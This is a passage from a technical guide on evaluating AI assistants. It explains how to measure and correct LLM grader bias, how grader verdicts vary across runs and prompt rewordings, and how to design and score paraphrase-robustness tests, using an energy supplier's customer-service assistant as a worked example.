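Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance, then

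$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The chance agreement, *p<sub>e</sub>*, is how often the staff and the grader would agree if they gave their verdicts independently at their actual overall rates. The staff mark 79% of replies right and the grader passes 81.25%, so they would agree that a reply was right 64.2% of the time and wrong 3.9% of the time. *p<sub>e</sub>* is therefore about 68.1%, which gives a kappa of 0.68. A grader that passed everything would get a kappa of 0. For comparison, if each member of staff marked 80 of the first 100 replies right, their kappa with each other was 0.75.

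Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, give a real example of misleading agreement. They had six graders judge whether AI models had called the right software tools. When the graders saw the correct sequence of calls, pairs of them gave the same verdict 79.1% of the time on average. When they didn't see it, agreement rose to 92.6%. Kappa rose from 0.419 to 0.559, but Verma and colleagues class both values as only moderate agreement. They attribute the higher percentage to the prompt, which made full marks the default when the correct sequence wasn't provided, so the verdicts varied less and matched more often.

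Kappa has a drawback too, since it depends on the share of answers that are right. If the assistant's accuracy rose to 95% and the grader kept the same two pass rates, kappa would fall from 0.68 to 0.50, although the grader would be no worse at recognising right or wrong answers. A report on a grader should therefore give the two pass rates as well as kappa.

### Correcting the grader's score

Let *θ* be the assistant's true accuracy, *r* the share of right answers that the grader passes, and *w* the share of wrong answers that it passes. The grader's overall pass rate is

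$$p = \theta r + (1-\theta)w.$$

With a true accuracy of 79%, this is 0.79 × 0.95 + 0.21 × 0.30, or 81.35%. The supplier can recover the true accuracy by solving the equation for *θ*:

$$\theta = \frac{p - w}{r - w} = \frac{0.8135 - 0.30}{0.95 - 0.30} = 0.79.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to grader models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also show that an uncorrected score can be too high or too low. The supplier's grader overstates accuracy when the true figure is below about 86%, because it passes more wrong answers than it fails right ones, and understates it above that point, where the reverse is true. It also understates differences between assistants, so a 10-point difference in accuracy appears as a 6.5-point difference in scores.

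The corrected figure has a margin of error that comes partly from the new scores and partly from the human labels used to estimate *r* and *w*. If the grader scores 5,000 more replies, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 4.6 points either way on the corrected accuracy. Counting the right answers among the 400 staff-labelled replies gives a smaller margin, 4.0 points. The correction is more useful the following month, when the supplier can apply the same *r* and *w* to new replies without labelling any of them.

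Reusing the rates is safe only if they haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction remains unbiased when the new replies come from a different distribution, if the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. The supplier's grader doesn't meet that condition, since it passes 45% of wrong answers about payment hardship but only 16% of those about tariffs. If the mix of topics changes, the supplier should apply the correction to each topic separately.

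### When the error rates change

Suppose the vendor releases a new model that writes more persuasively but is no more accurate. The grader passes 50% of the new model's wrong answers, up from 30% for the old one, so the score rises from 81.35% to 85.55%. The old correction increases this false gain from 4.2 points to 6.5, because it puts the old model at 79% and the new one at 85.5%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind. He used two graders to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. For each grader he calculated Youden's *J*, the gap between the two pass rates (*r* − *w*). A perfect grader has a *J* of 1, and one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a *J* of 0. The supplier's grader has a *J* of 0.65.

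| Subject | Grader | *J* on Gemma 3's answers | *J* on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 |

In biology, Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, but did much better on Qwen's. Applying the same correction to both models' scores can reverse their ranking. Fiedler found a case in the harder of his two subjects where the corrected result favoured the less accurate model with statistical confidence. His simulations also include cases where a shared correction was worse than no correction.

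The supplier should therefore label some replies from each model before it compares their scores. Fiedler suggests checking whether *J* clearly differs between the models. If it does, they shouldn't share a correction. When *J* is small, he advises treating every estimate with caution, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error.

An update to the grader can have a similar effect. kaiqi compares two versions of a Microsoft evaluator that judges whether an AI agent understood and met the user's request. Agreement with human experts rose from 66.0% to 75.7%. Precision, the share of the evaluator's passes that the experts also passed, rose from 61.6% to 90.5%, while recall, the share of the experts' passes that the evaluator also passed, fell from 83.3% to 62.2%. These definitions assume that a pass is the positive result, which the post doesn't state. If both versions graded the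 same replies, the new one passed only about half as many. A customer who saw its agent's score fall that far might look for a fault in the agent.

The supplier can guard against this by keeping its 400 labelled replies and running any new version of the grader on them. That gives new values of *r* and *w* without more labelling, as long as the right answers haven't changed.

### Combining human labels with grader scores

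A small sample of human labels gives a noisy estimate of accuracy, and a large set of grader scores gives a biased one, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. A refined version called PPI++ estimates accuracy as

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{sample}}).$$

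Here *ȳ* is the accuracy that people found in the labelled sample, *p*<sub>sample</sub> is the grader's pass rate on that sample, and *p*<sub>rest</sub> is its pass rate on the unlabelled replies. The difference between the pass rates suggests whether the labelled sample was unusually hard or easy. The weight *λ* is larger when the grader's verdicts follow the human labels more closely.

Suppose the supplier's next sample of 400 happens to contain more hard queries than usual. Staff find that 77% of the replies are right, and the grader passes 80% of them. On 5,000 other replies from the same month, the grader passes 81.35%. With *λ* at about 0.66, the best value for this grader, the estimate is 77 + 0.66 × (81.35 − 80), or 77.9%, which is closer to the true 79% than the staff's figure of 77%.

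The margin of error shrinks from about 4 points to 3, which would otherwise take about 700 human labels. But even if the grader scored an unlimited number of replies, the result would be no more precise than one from about 740 human labels, because the grader's verdicts don't match the staff's closely enough.

PPI++ generally needs fresh labels for each model, as Fiedler points out, so the supplier can't use labels for one assistant's replies to evaluate another assistant. Old labels can also bias the estimate. Suppose customers start asking harder questions and accuracy falls to 70%, while the grader's two pass rates stay the same. The grader's overall pass rate falls to 75.5%. Rogan and Gladen's correction would recover the true 70% from this figure, but PPI++ with the original 400 labels would give about 75%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan and Gladen's correction because it avoids this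 bias, although it can have a higher variance.

The right method also depends on how the supplier chooses which queries to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on these methods assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. If staff label more replies wherever the last batch went badly, they need one of the newer methods designed for adaptive sampling.

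*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simpler method, using the grader's scores to organise the sample of replies that people judge. For instance, the supplier could sample some replies that the grader passed and some that it failed, then weight the human results for each group by that group's share of all replies. More elaborate corrections are worth adding only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost.

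### Repeated runs

A grader can also give different verdicts on the same replies. Yagubyan took 29 tasks, each with two replies, and asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times which reply was better. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the grader's own majority. A grader never changed its verdict on about 30% of the tasks, but on another 28%, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority.

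Yagubyan deliberately made the test hard by choosing pairs of good replies that were close in quality. He also randomized the order of the replies, so some of the changes may come from a preference for whichever reply came first. When temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was 0, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Microsoft also saw variation at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 scored the same input 100 times, giving it 3 out of 5 in 40 runs and 4 in the other 60. None of the five graders gave a score below 3. Since 3 is the pass mark in the post's sample output, the pass-or-fail result probably wouldn't have changed.

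Running the grader several times and taking a majority vote reduces this variation. In Yagubyan's data, a vote of 11 runs had a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. But voting doesn't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time. Voting also matters less for an average over thousands of replies, because the supplier's estimates of *r* and *w* already include the effect of random changes, provided the grader runs the same way in both cases.

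### Rewording the grader's instructions

Yagubyan also wrote a second version of the grader's prompt, with the same meaning but different wording and step-by-step instructions. The new prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Those cases came from only 10 questions, each put to both graders, so the 25% rate is very uncertain.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran a much larger test, with 880 items and 25 graders. Each grader judged every item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instructions. For example, one wording asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". The researchers measured how often each grader agreed with itself across the two wordings, then subtracted how often it did so when the wording stayed the same. This separates the effect of the wording from random variation.

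| Task | Possible verdicts | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Judge whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two replies | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Models from the same company tend to have similar weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also grouped the graders by company in their analysis. After that adjustment, only the first two losses were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest effect they considered important in practice. They tested no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that each pair of instructions asked for the same judgement.

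Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues converted the ratings to high (4 or 5) or low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. The supplier should therefore have its grader assign a pass or a fail unless it needs finer distinctions.

The software around a grader can also affect its consistency. When the researchers called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly, it gave the same coherence rating twice in 99.8% of cases. When they ran it through an agent program that sent items in batches of 50, it did so in 68.4% of cases. A company should validate its grader in the setup it will use.

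Trivial edits to a grader's prompt can change what its scores mean. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typos, line breaks and synonyms to the instructions of seven graders. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it is used to separate a student's ability from the properties of the exam questions. The study used it to separate the quality of the graded material from the effect of each prompt version. The tests covered summaries, conversations, general replies and images, and no grader was acceptably consistent on every criterion.

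In a follow-up test on conversations, more detailed instructions usually helped the graders. Asking them to reason step by step made GPT-4o more consistent at judging whether a conversation sounded natural, but it made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria.

### Hard cases and reference answers

Verma and colleagues tested graders on 3,808 synthetic records of business tasks that required several software tools. Five models attempted the tasks, and six graders judged the attempts with and without access to the correct sequence of tool calls, for a total of 321,648 evaluations. A fixed program also scored the attempts on the four aspects the graders judged, such as whether the model chose the right tools. The researchers measured how closely each grader's scores matched the program's, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match and unrelated verdicts would average 50%.

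Graders did worse as the requests became more ambiguous, especially without a reference. Verma and colleagues report that on the hardest requests, all six graders converged on 77% to 82%, whatever their size. Their detailed results range more widely, from 69% to 85%, depending on which model's attempts the graders were judging. But when judging the same model, the best and worst graders were never much more than four points apart, so a larger grader would have made little difference. Combining the six didn't help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

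In a check of 120 hard records, one human annotator agreed with 92.7% of the automatic grader's scores overall, but with only 82.5% of its scores for whether the model had given each tool the right inputs. The grader penalised some harmless extra inputs that the annotator accepted.

Giving the grader the correct answer improved the match for some of the six graders but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because these two marked down sequences that would have worked but differed from the reference. The supplier can check for this by running its grader on the 400 labelled replies twice, with and without the staff's reference answers in the prompt.

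## Building a test of robustness to paraphrased queries

The energy supplier's 400 labelled queries came from real customers, so they contain a mix of wordings, and the assistant's 79% is an average over that mix. The figure doesn't show whether the mistakes depend on what customers need or on how they word it. If the assistant gets every question about exit fees wrong, the supplier should look at its documents. If it gets them wrong only when customers write "get out of my contract" instead of "exit fee", the documents may be fine. To tell these cases apart, the supplier has to ask the same question in several wordings.

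Tests of this kind owe much to CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. They borrowed the idea of behavioural testing from software engineering, where testers compare a program's inputs and outputs without looking at its code. For each skill, such as handling negation, CheckList suggests up to three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple items with known answers.
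- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the output the same. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline, for example, shouldn't change whether a model classes the tweet as positive or negative.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet shouldn't make its rating more positive.

In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

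An invariance test takes little effort to build because it compares two outputs with each other and needs no reference answer. The paraphrase test described here also checks every reply against a reference answer, so that repeating the same wrong answer doesn't count as a pass.

### Deciding what to vary

The supplier can try several prompt templates and keep the best one, but it has to accept whatever wording customers use in their queries. Before launch, it should therefore test with its intended template held constant and the queries varied. If it is still choosing a template, or if its developers often edit the current one, it should vary the template too.

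Results for reworded instructions don't carry over to reworded queries. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested thousands of wordings of the instruction templates for 39 tasks. A model could cope well with reworded instructions and still misunderstand a customer who writes "leccy" for electricity.

Varying both the wording and the template quickly increases the number of replies needed. With 100 questions, five wordings of each and four templates, the assistant must produce 2,000 replies. For some of their models, Mizrahi and colleagues instead picked a template at random for each item, scored the whole set, and repeated this 20 times. Random picks can estimate average accuracy with fewer replies, but they can't show whether the assistant gets a question right in every wording unless the picks eventually cover them all.

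### Collecting the wordings

The supplier can take wordings from its logs, ask people to express a given need, or have a language model rewrite existing queries.

| Source | Main advantage | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Query logs | Customers' own words, including slang and fragments | People who phone instead or give up, and alternative wordings of rare questions |
| People asked to state a need | Several wordings of any question, from groups the supplier chooses | Real worry and confusion, and any group the supplier doesn't recruit |
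| A language model | Hundreds of wordings in minutes | Much of the dialect, second-language grammar and abruptness of real queries |

Staff who take paraphrases from query logs have to decide which queries express the same need. "Leccy bill gone mad" and "Why is this bill higher than the last one?" probably do. Customers who aren't confident writing in English may avoid the website, so even a large log can contain few of their wordings.

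When the supplier asks people for wordings, it should give them a situation instead of a question, because people who are shown a question are likely to copy its vocabulary. For instance, it could show them two bills dated March and ask what they would type. It should also recruit speakers of local dialects and people who use English as a second language, and score each group's wordings separately.

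Language models are the easiest source of paraphrases, but the instructions they are given limit what they produce. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) asked a model for five paraphrases of each test question and told it to avoid negations. This reduces the risk of reversing the meaning, but it also discourages wordings such as "Why hasn't my refund arrived?" Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrases may not cover the full variety of real language, and they plan to try some written by users.

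Machine paraphrases may also be easier than real queries. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a language model may standardise the language as it rewrites a question, or that models may cope better with text written by models. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) always used a paraphraser from a different model family than the model under test, so that the tested model wouldn't benefit from its own style. This doesn't help if all models write more neatly than customers do.

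A paraphrase test leaves out two kinds of real query, wherever its paraphrases come from. Some queries, such as "My bill's wrong", are too vague to answer, so the right response is to ask what looks wrong. Others contain a false premise. "Why did you raise my direct debit without telling me?" may come from a customer who overlooked the supplier's letter, in which case the right answer has to correct the premise. Neither kind is a paraphrase of a clear question on the same subject, because the right answer is different. The supplier should include such queries in its accuracy sample, with their own reference answers.

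### Checking that the right answer stays the same

Romanou and colleagues accept a changed question if the expected answer is still right and the change hasn't removed any information needed to reach it. This is a better rule for a robustness test than general similarity, because a very small edit can change the answer. For example, CheckList includes the pair "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?"

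Two questions can also mean nearly the same thing but need different replies. CheckList treats "Are tigers heavier than insects?" and "What is heavier, insects or tigers?" as duplicates. That is reasonable for a website that wants to merge repeated questions, but the answer to the first is "yes" and to the second, "tigers".

Suppose customers can leave a fixed tariff early for a £50 fee. The original question is "Can I leave my fixed tariff before it ends?"

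| Proposed wording | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "ok to quit my fixed deal early?" | Keep | The same rule answers it |
| "Am I stuck on my fixed tariff until it ends?" | Keep | The same rule answers it, but the reply now starts with "No" |
| "Can I leave my fixed tariff when it ends?" | Reject | The fee no longer applies |
| "Can I leave my tariff early?" | Reject | The answer depends on the type of tariff |

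The second wording would look like a changed question if the reference answer were "Yes". The supplier avoids this by writing reference answers as full statements, such as "Customers can leave a fixed tariff early for £50".

Human review catches many bad paraphrases. A member of Mizrahi's team read about 5,000 machine-written templates and rejected 10% of those for one group of tasks and about 16% for another. None of the three generation methods was reliably best. The method with the fewest rejections on the first group (4%) had the most on the second (19%).

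Mizrahi and colleagues then compared the models' rankings before and after removing the bad templates. The rankings barely changed, and they concluded that manual checking may be unnecessary. But their conclusion concerns rankings based on a model's best and average scores. A test that reports the share of questions answered correctly in every wording still needs its paraphrases checked, because a single bad one can make a question count as failed. If 10% of paraphrases are bad and each question has four of them, about 34% of questions will have at least one bad paraphrase (1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, if the errors are independent). An assistant that failed on every bad paraphrase but answered everything else correctly would then be right in every wording on only about 66% of questions.

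Reviewers need checking too, because when almost every paraphrase is good, a careless reviewer who approves everything looks much like a careful one. Romanou and colleagues therefore mixed in deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the total. They also had GPT-4o rate the paraphrases, which it had written itself. Its ratings matched the rounded average of three human experts' ratings in 83% of cases, but the rank correlation was only 0.447. A model's approval is therefore useful as a first filter but does not replace human review.

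Simple automatic rules for filtering paraphrases can introduce errors. Navarro Carranza's software rejected a paraphrase if it was empty, identical to the original or less than 60% as long. After several failed attempts, it used the original question instead. When he inspected the paraphrases manually, he still found some that had added or lost information. The length rule would also reject many short queries like those students wrote in the Warsaw study. Reusing the original makes a model look more robust than it is, because the question hasn't changed.

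In the constructed example, two staff members review 480 proposed wordings and reject 62, or 13%. The supplier uses four of the accepted wordings for each of its 100 questions and reports the rejection rate alongside its results.

### Measuring random variation

To separate the effect of a paraphrase from random variation, the supplier has to ask the exact same question again, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did when they tested graders. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes this as drawing a new answer to each question with a new seed, the number that sets a model's random choices.

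Suppose the assistant answers a question correctly 90% of the time as originally worded and 60% of the time when it is paraphrased. If each version is run once, one answer will be right and the other wrong 42% of the time. But two runs of the original will differ in this way 18% of the time, and two runs of the paraphrase 48% of the time. The average of those two rates is 33%, so the change of wording accounts for only the remaining 9 percentage points.

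The subtraction works for any pair of wordings. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the chances of a right answer in the two wordings and the runs are independent, then

$$\underbrace{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}_{\text{different wordings}}-\underbrace{\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}_{\text{same wording, averaged}}=(p_1-p_2)^2.$$

The result is zero when the wording does not affect accuracy, however random the assistant's answers are. The supplier has to rerun the paraphrases as well as the originals, because one may produce more random variation than the other. It then averages each rate over all its questions and subtracts one average from the other.

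Romanou and colleagues split the variation in verdicts in a similar way, into differences between questions, between wordings of a question, and between repeated runs of the same wording. They ran each wording only once, so they couldn't separate the last two sources. They therefore treat their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper limit.

Random variation especially affects the share of questions that an assistant gets right every time. If it has a 95% chance of answering correctly in each of five wordings, it will get all five right only 77% of the time. The supplier should therefore also ask each original question five times. If the assistant gets 72% of questions right in all five reruns and 61% right in all five wordings, wording accounts for 11 points of the 39-point shortfall from 100%.

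*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce randomness, unless the system will run at that temperature. If a model has a 60% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 40% chance on another, at 0 it may always get the first right and the second wrong. This removes the randomness within each question but increases the differences between questions.

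Miller recommends asking each question several times to get a more precise average score. In his example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

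### Scoring replies in any phrasing

Paraphrasing a query tends to change the wording of the reply, so a rule that compares words, such as F1, is a poor choice here. The supplier should list the facts that a right answer must contain. A reply to the exit-fee question passes if it conveys, in any words, that the customer can leave early for a £50 fee and doesn't contradict either fact.

A strict scoring rule can distort the results of even a simple test. Mizrahi and colleagues scored many of their tasks by exact match, which they call "somewhat strict". Navarro Carranza asked for a single letter from a list of options, and concluded that some errors seemed to come from the rigid format rather than a lack of knowledge. He also had to write his software so that it wouldn't read the "A" in "Answer: C" as the model's choice.

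If the supplier uses a grader model, it should give the grader the same wording that the assistant received. Otherwise the grader could mark "No, you can leave for £50" wrong because the original question called for a "Yes". The supplier also needs to check the grader's two pass rates on paraphrased queries, since they may differ from the earlier measurements.

### Four measures and the decisions they serve

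Suppose there are *n* questions, each in *m* wordings. Let *s<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if the system answers question *i* correctly in wording *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. Mean accuracy over wordings is

$$M=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_{ij}.$$

All-wordings accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly under every wording tested:

$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{m}s_{ij}.$$

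The product is 1 only if all *m* verdicts are 1, so a single failure counts as much as five.

Consistency ignores whether the answers are right. If *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the content of the system's answer, then

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[a_{i1}=a_{i2}=\dots=a_{im}\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if all the answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Lunardi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so they could simply count the distinct options a model chose. For written replies, a person or a grader model has to decide whether two answers amount to the same thing.

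The fourth measure is for prompt templates. If *A<sub>t</sub>* is the accuracy with template *t* on the same set of queries, the spread is

$$S=\max_t A_t-\min_t A_t.$$

| Measure | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over wordings | How many wrong answers to plan for |
| All-wordings accuracy | Whether customers can rely on the answer however they ask |
| Consistency | Where to look for unstable answers when nobody has labelled them |
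| Spread across templates | Whether to retest after editing the template |

Mean accuracy predicts the number of mistakes in deployment only if the supplier weights each wording by its share of the log, as it did with topics.

All-wordings accuracy suits topics where a wrong answer does serious harm, such as disconnection or medical equipment. Romanou and colleagues cite an argument from earlier research that worst-case performance across prompt variants is more informative than the average. All-wordings accuracy applies that idea to each question separately. Both all-wordings accuracy and consistency can only stay the same or fall as the supplier adds wordings, so results from tests with different numbers of wordings are not comparable.

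Mizrahi and colleagues also recommend different measures for templates, depending on the use. In another hypothetical comparison, a company tries two models with three templates each.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Best | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 84% | 82% | 80% | 84% | 82% | 4 points |
| Model D | 90% | 75% | 60% | 90% | 75% | 30 points |

A company that will use one fixed template can choose Model D and the first template. If every department writes its own template, Model C is safer. For a product that serves many tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues multiply the best score by one minus the gap between the best and average scores. This gives 0.82 for Model C and 0.77 for Model D.

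The best score needs confirming on new queries, because the winning template may have come first by chance. If ten templates each had a true accuracy of 80%, and the company tested each on a separate random sample of 100 queries, the highest score would be about 86% on average.

### Two systems on 100 questions

The choice of measure can change which of two systems scores higher. In this constructed example, two systems answer 100 questions in five wordings each, the original and four paraphrases. System A gets 80 questions right in every wording and gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 20 every time. System B gets 50 questions right in all five wordings and each of the other 50 right in three of the five, always including the original.

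| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 80% | 100% |
| Mean accuracy over wordings | 80% | 80% |
| All-wordings accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Consistency | 100% | 50% |

System B gets 250 right answers from the first 50 questions and 150 from the rest, so its mean accuracy is 400 out of 500, or 80%. It would have been 20 points ahead on a test that used only the original wording, but it is 30 points behind on all-wordings accuracy.

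The number of paraphrases affects the result. System B's all-wordings accuracy would be about 75% with the original and one random paraphrase of each question, and about 58% with two paraphrases. With all four, it is 50%. System A's would be 80% in each case.

Which system is better depends on how the supplier plans to use it. System A's mistakes all concern the same 20 questions, so the supplier could identify those questions and send them to staff. Without that safeguard, customers with one of those 20 questions would get a wrong answer however often they rephrased it. System B's mistakes are harder to avoid because they depend on how the customer words the question. But if the website let customers choose from a menu of the 100 questions in their original wording, System B would answer them all correctly.

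### Resampling whole questions

Five answers to the same question aren't independent evidence, just as several messages from one customer aren't. For System A, knowing whether the first answer is right is always enough to know whether the other four are, so its 500 answers provide no more information about its accuracy than 100 answers, one per question, would.

The supplier can use bootstrapping to calculate an interval that accounts for correlation among the five verdicts on each question. It draws 100 questions at random from its 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all five verdicts with each question it draws. It then calculates the measure, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

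| Mean accuracy | Treating 500 answers as independent | Resampling whole questions |
|---|---|---|
| System A, 80% | about 76% to 84% | about 72% to 88% |
| System B, 80% | about 76% to 84% | about 76% to 84% |

The correct interval for System A is more than twice as wide as the naive one. Adding questions would narrow the correct interval, but adding wordings wouldn't. For System B, the two methods give nearly the same interval because its mistakes are spread across more questions.

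Miller gives a formula for the same correction. Where *s̄* is the mean of all *N* verdicts and SE is the standard error that treats them as independent, the corrected standard error is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\ne j}(s_{ij}-\bar s)(s_{ik}-\bar s)}.$$

The added terms are positive when answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Miller applied this to a mathematics test that poses each problem in several languages, which is much like paraphrasing it, and the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

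When resampling questions to compare two systems, the supplier should keep both systems' verdicts on each question together and calculate the difference in accuracy for each resample. System A's 30-point lead on all-wordings accuracy has an interval of about 21 to 39 points if System A always gets right the questions that System B always gets right. If all of System A's 20 failures are among those questions, the interval is about 15 to 45 points. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so a table of them wouldn't show which interval applies.

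### Typical errors and their signs

If a paraphrase accidentally changes the question, several unrelated systems will often fail on that wording but answer the other wordings correctly. Their replies may also agree with each other and be correct for the changed question. The supplier should read every wording that most systems fail on before attributing the failures to the systems. Some of these wordings will be valid but difficult, and should stay in the test.

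Paraphrases that are too close to the original make a model look robust because the wording has barely changed. One sign is a low edit distance, which works like word error rate but divides by the length of the longer text. Frank and Afli (2025) used it in *PTEB* to help choose a paraphraser. The model that best preserved the original meaning, with an average rating of 4.44 out of 5, had an edit distance of only 0.55. They chose a faster model with a rating of 4.26 and a distance of 0.81. Another sign, from Lunardi and colleagues, is that adding paraphrases doesn't increase the number of distinct answers. This can also happen when a model gives the same answer whatever the wording, so the supplier still has to read the paraphrases.

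High consistency with low accuracy suggests that a system keeps making the same mistakes. Among the smaller models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. The difference *C* − *W* is the share of questions to which a system gives the same wrong answer every time. It is 20% for System A and 0% for System B, so System A's perfect consistency includes 20 questions that it gets wrong every time.

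Assistants that search documents can also fail during the search. The search may find the tariff rules for "exit fee" but not for "get out of my contract", leaving the model to answer without them. Frank and Afli found that embedding models, which many search systems use to match queries to documents, generally scored lower on similarity tests after paraphrasing. Those tests compared pairs of texts, so they don't show how often a company's search would fail.

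To tell whether errors on paraphrased queries come from the search or the model, the supplier has to record which documents the search returns for each wording. Suppose the assistant answers 40 paraphrases incorrectly, and the search failed to return the right document for 28 of them. When the supplier repeats those 28 with the right document in the prompt, the assistant answers 25 correctly. Most of its apparent sensitivity to wording therefore comes from the search, and replacing the model would not fix that.

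## What paraphrase experiments have found

A paraphrase test takes staff time, so the energy supplier may want to know how much wording usually matters before building one. Published results seem to conflict. When researchers reword the questions, models lose several points of accuracy in some experiments and almost none in others. According to one study, much of the reported sensitivity comes from poor scoring.

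Researchers have been concerned about sensitivity to wording since at least 2020, when CheckList was published. Recent papers often cite Mizrahi and colleagues' tests of reworded instructions and a 2023 study by Sclar, Choi and colleagues, which reported that small formatting changes in a prompt, such as different spaces or separators, could greatly affect accuracy.

### Reworded questions on six benchmarks

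Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of nearly every question, and the four answer options stayed the same. Each model had to reply with the number of an option. The researchers always took each model's most probable reply, so repeated runs would not differ by chance.

On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions in a benchmark across the six wordings. It gave three or four different answers to 2% to 6% of the questions.

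Some very weak models probably make these averages look better than they should. Six of the 34 averaged about 24% accuracy, roughly what guessing would give, and their scores on each benchmark were almost identical. They most likely chose the same option number every time, which counts as perfect consistency. If so, the other 28 models gave more than one answer to about 18% to 36% of questions. Among the larger models, however, the more accurate ones were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79.

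To see how wording affected accuracy, Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 versions of each test by picking one of the six wordings at random for each question. On MMLU, they classed 28 models as scoring higher on the original wording than on these mixed versions, five as level and one as lower. This is strong evidence that rewording lowers scores, but it doesn't show by how much. With thousands of questions in each version, the mixed scores vary very little, so even a small drop puts the original score outside their range.

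The average drop could be anywhere from about one point to about five. On the original wording, the models averaged 59% with each benchmark weighted equally and 55% with each question weighted equally. The paper reports 54% for both the first and the last paraphrase but doesn't specify which kind of average this is, and the figures don't cover exactly the same questions.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. At 0.9, about 95% of pairs of models keep their order. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were already far apart. A buyer usually chooses between a few models with similar scores, and those pairs are the most likely to change order.

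The study has other weaknesses. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to answer with a single number, without reasoning first. When the researchers let some of them reason, accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency fell by about 7%. The researchers planned to check the paraphrases manually but had not yet done so. Lunardi and colleagues cite indirect evidence that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, noting that the first and last were equally difficult and that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew. Both results could also occur if some paraphrases had changed the question.

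The models may also have seen the original questions in training, which would give that wording an advantage. A company's own queries have no widely published original wording, so the drop in accuracy may not apply to them, though individual answers might still change when a query is reworded. A buyer with only a typo-based score has no information about this instability, because a typo leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

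### Reworded templates and rigid scoring

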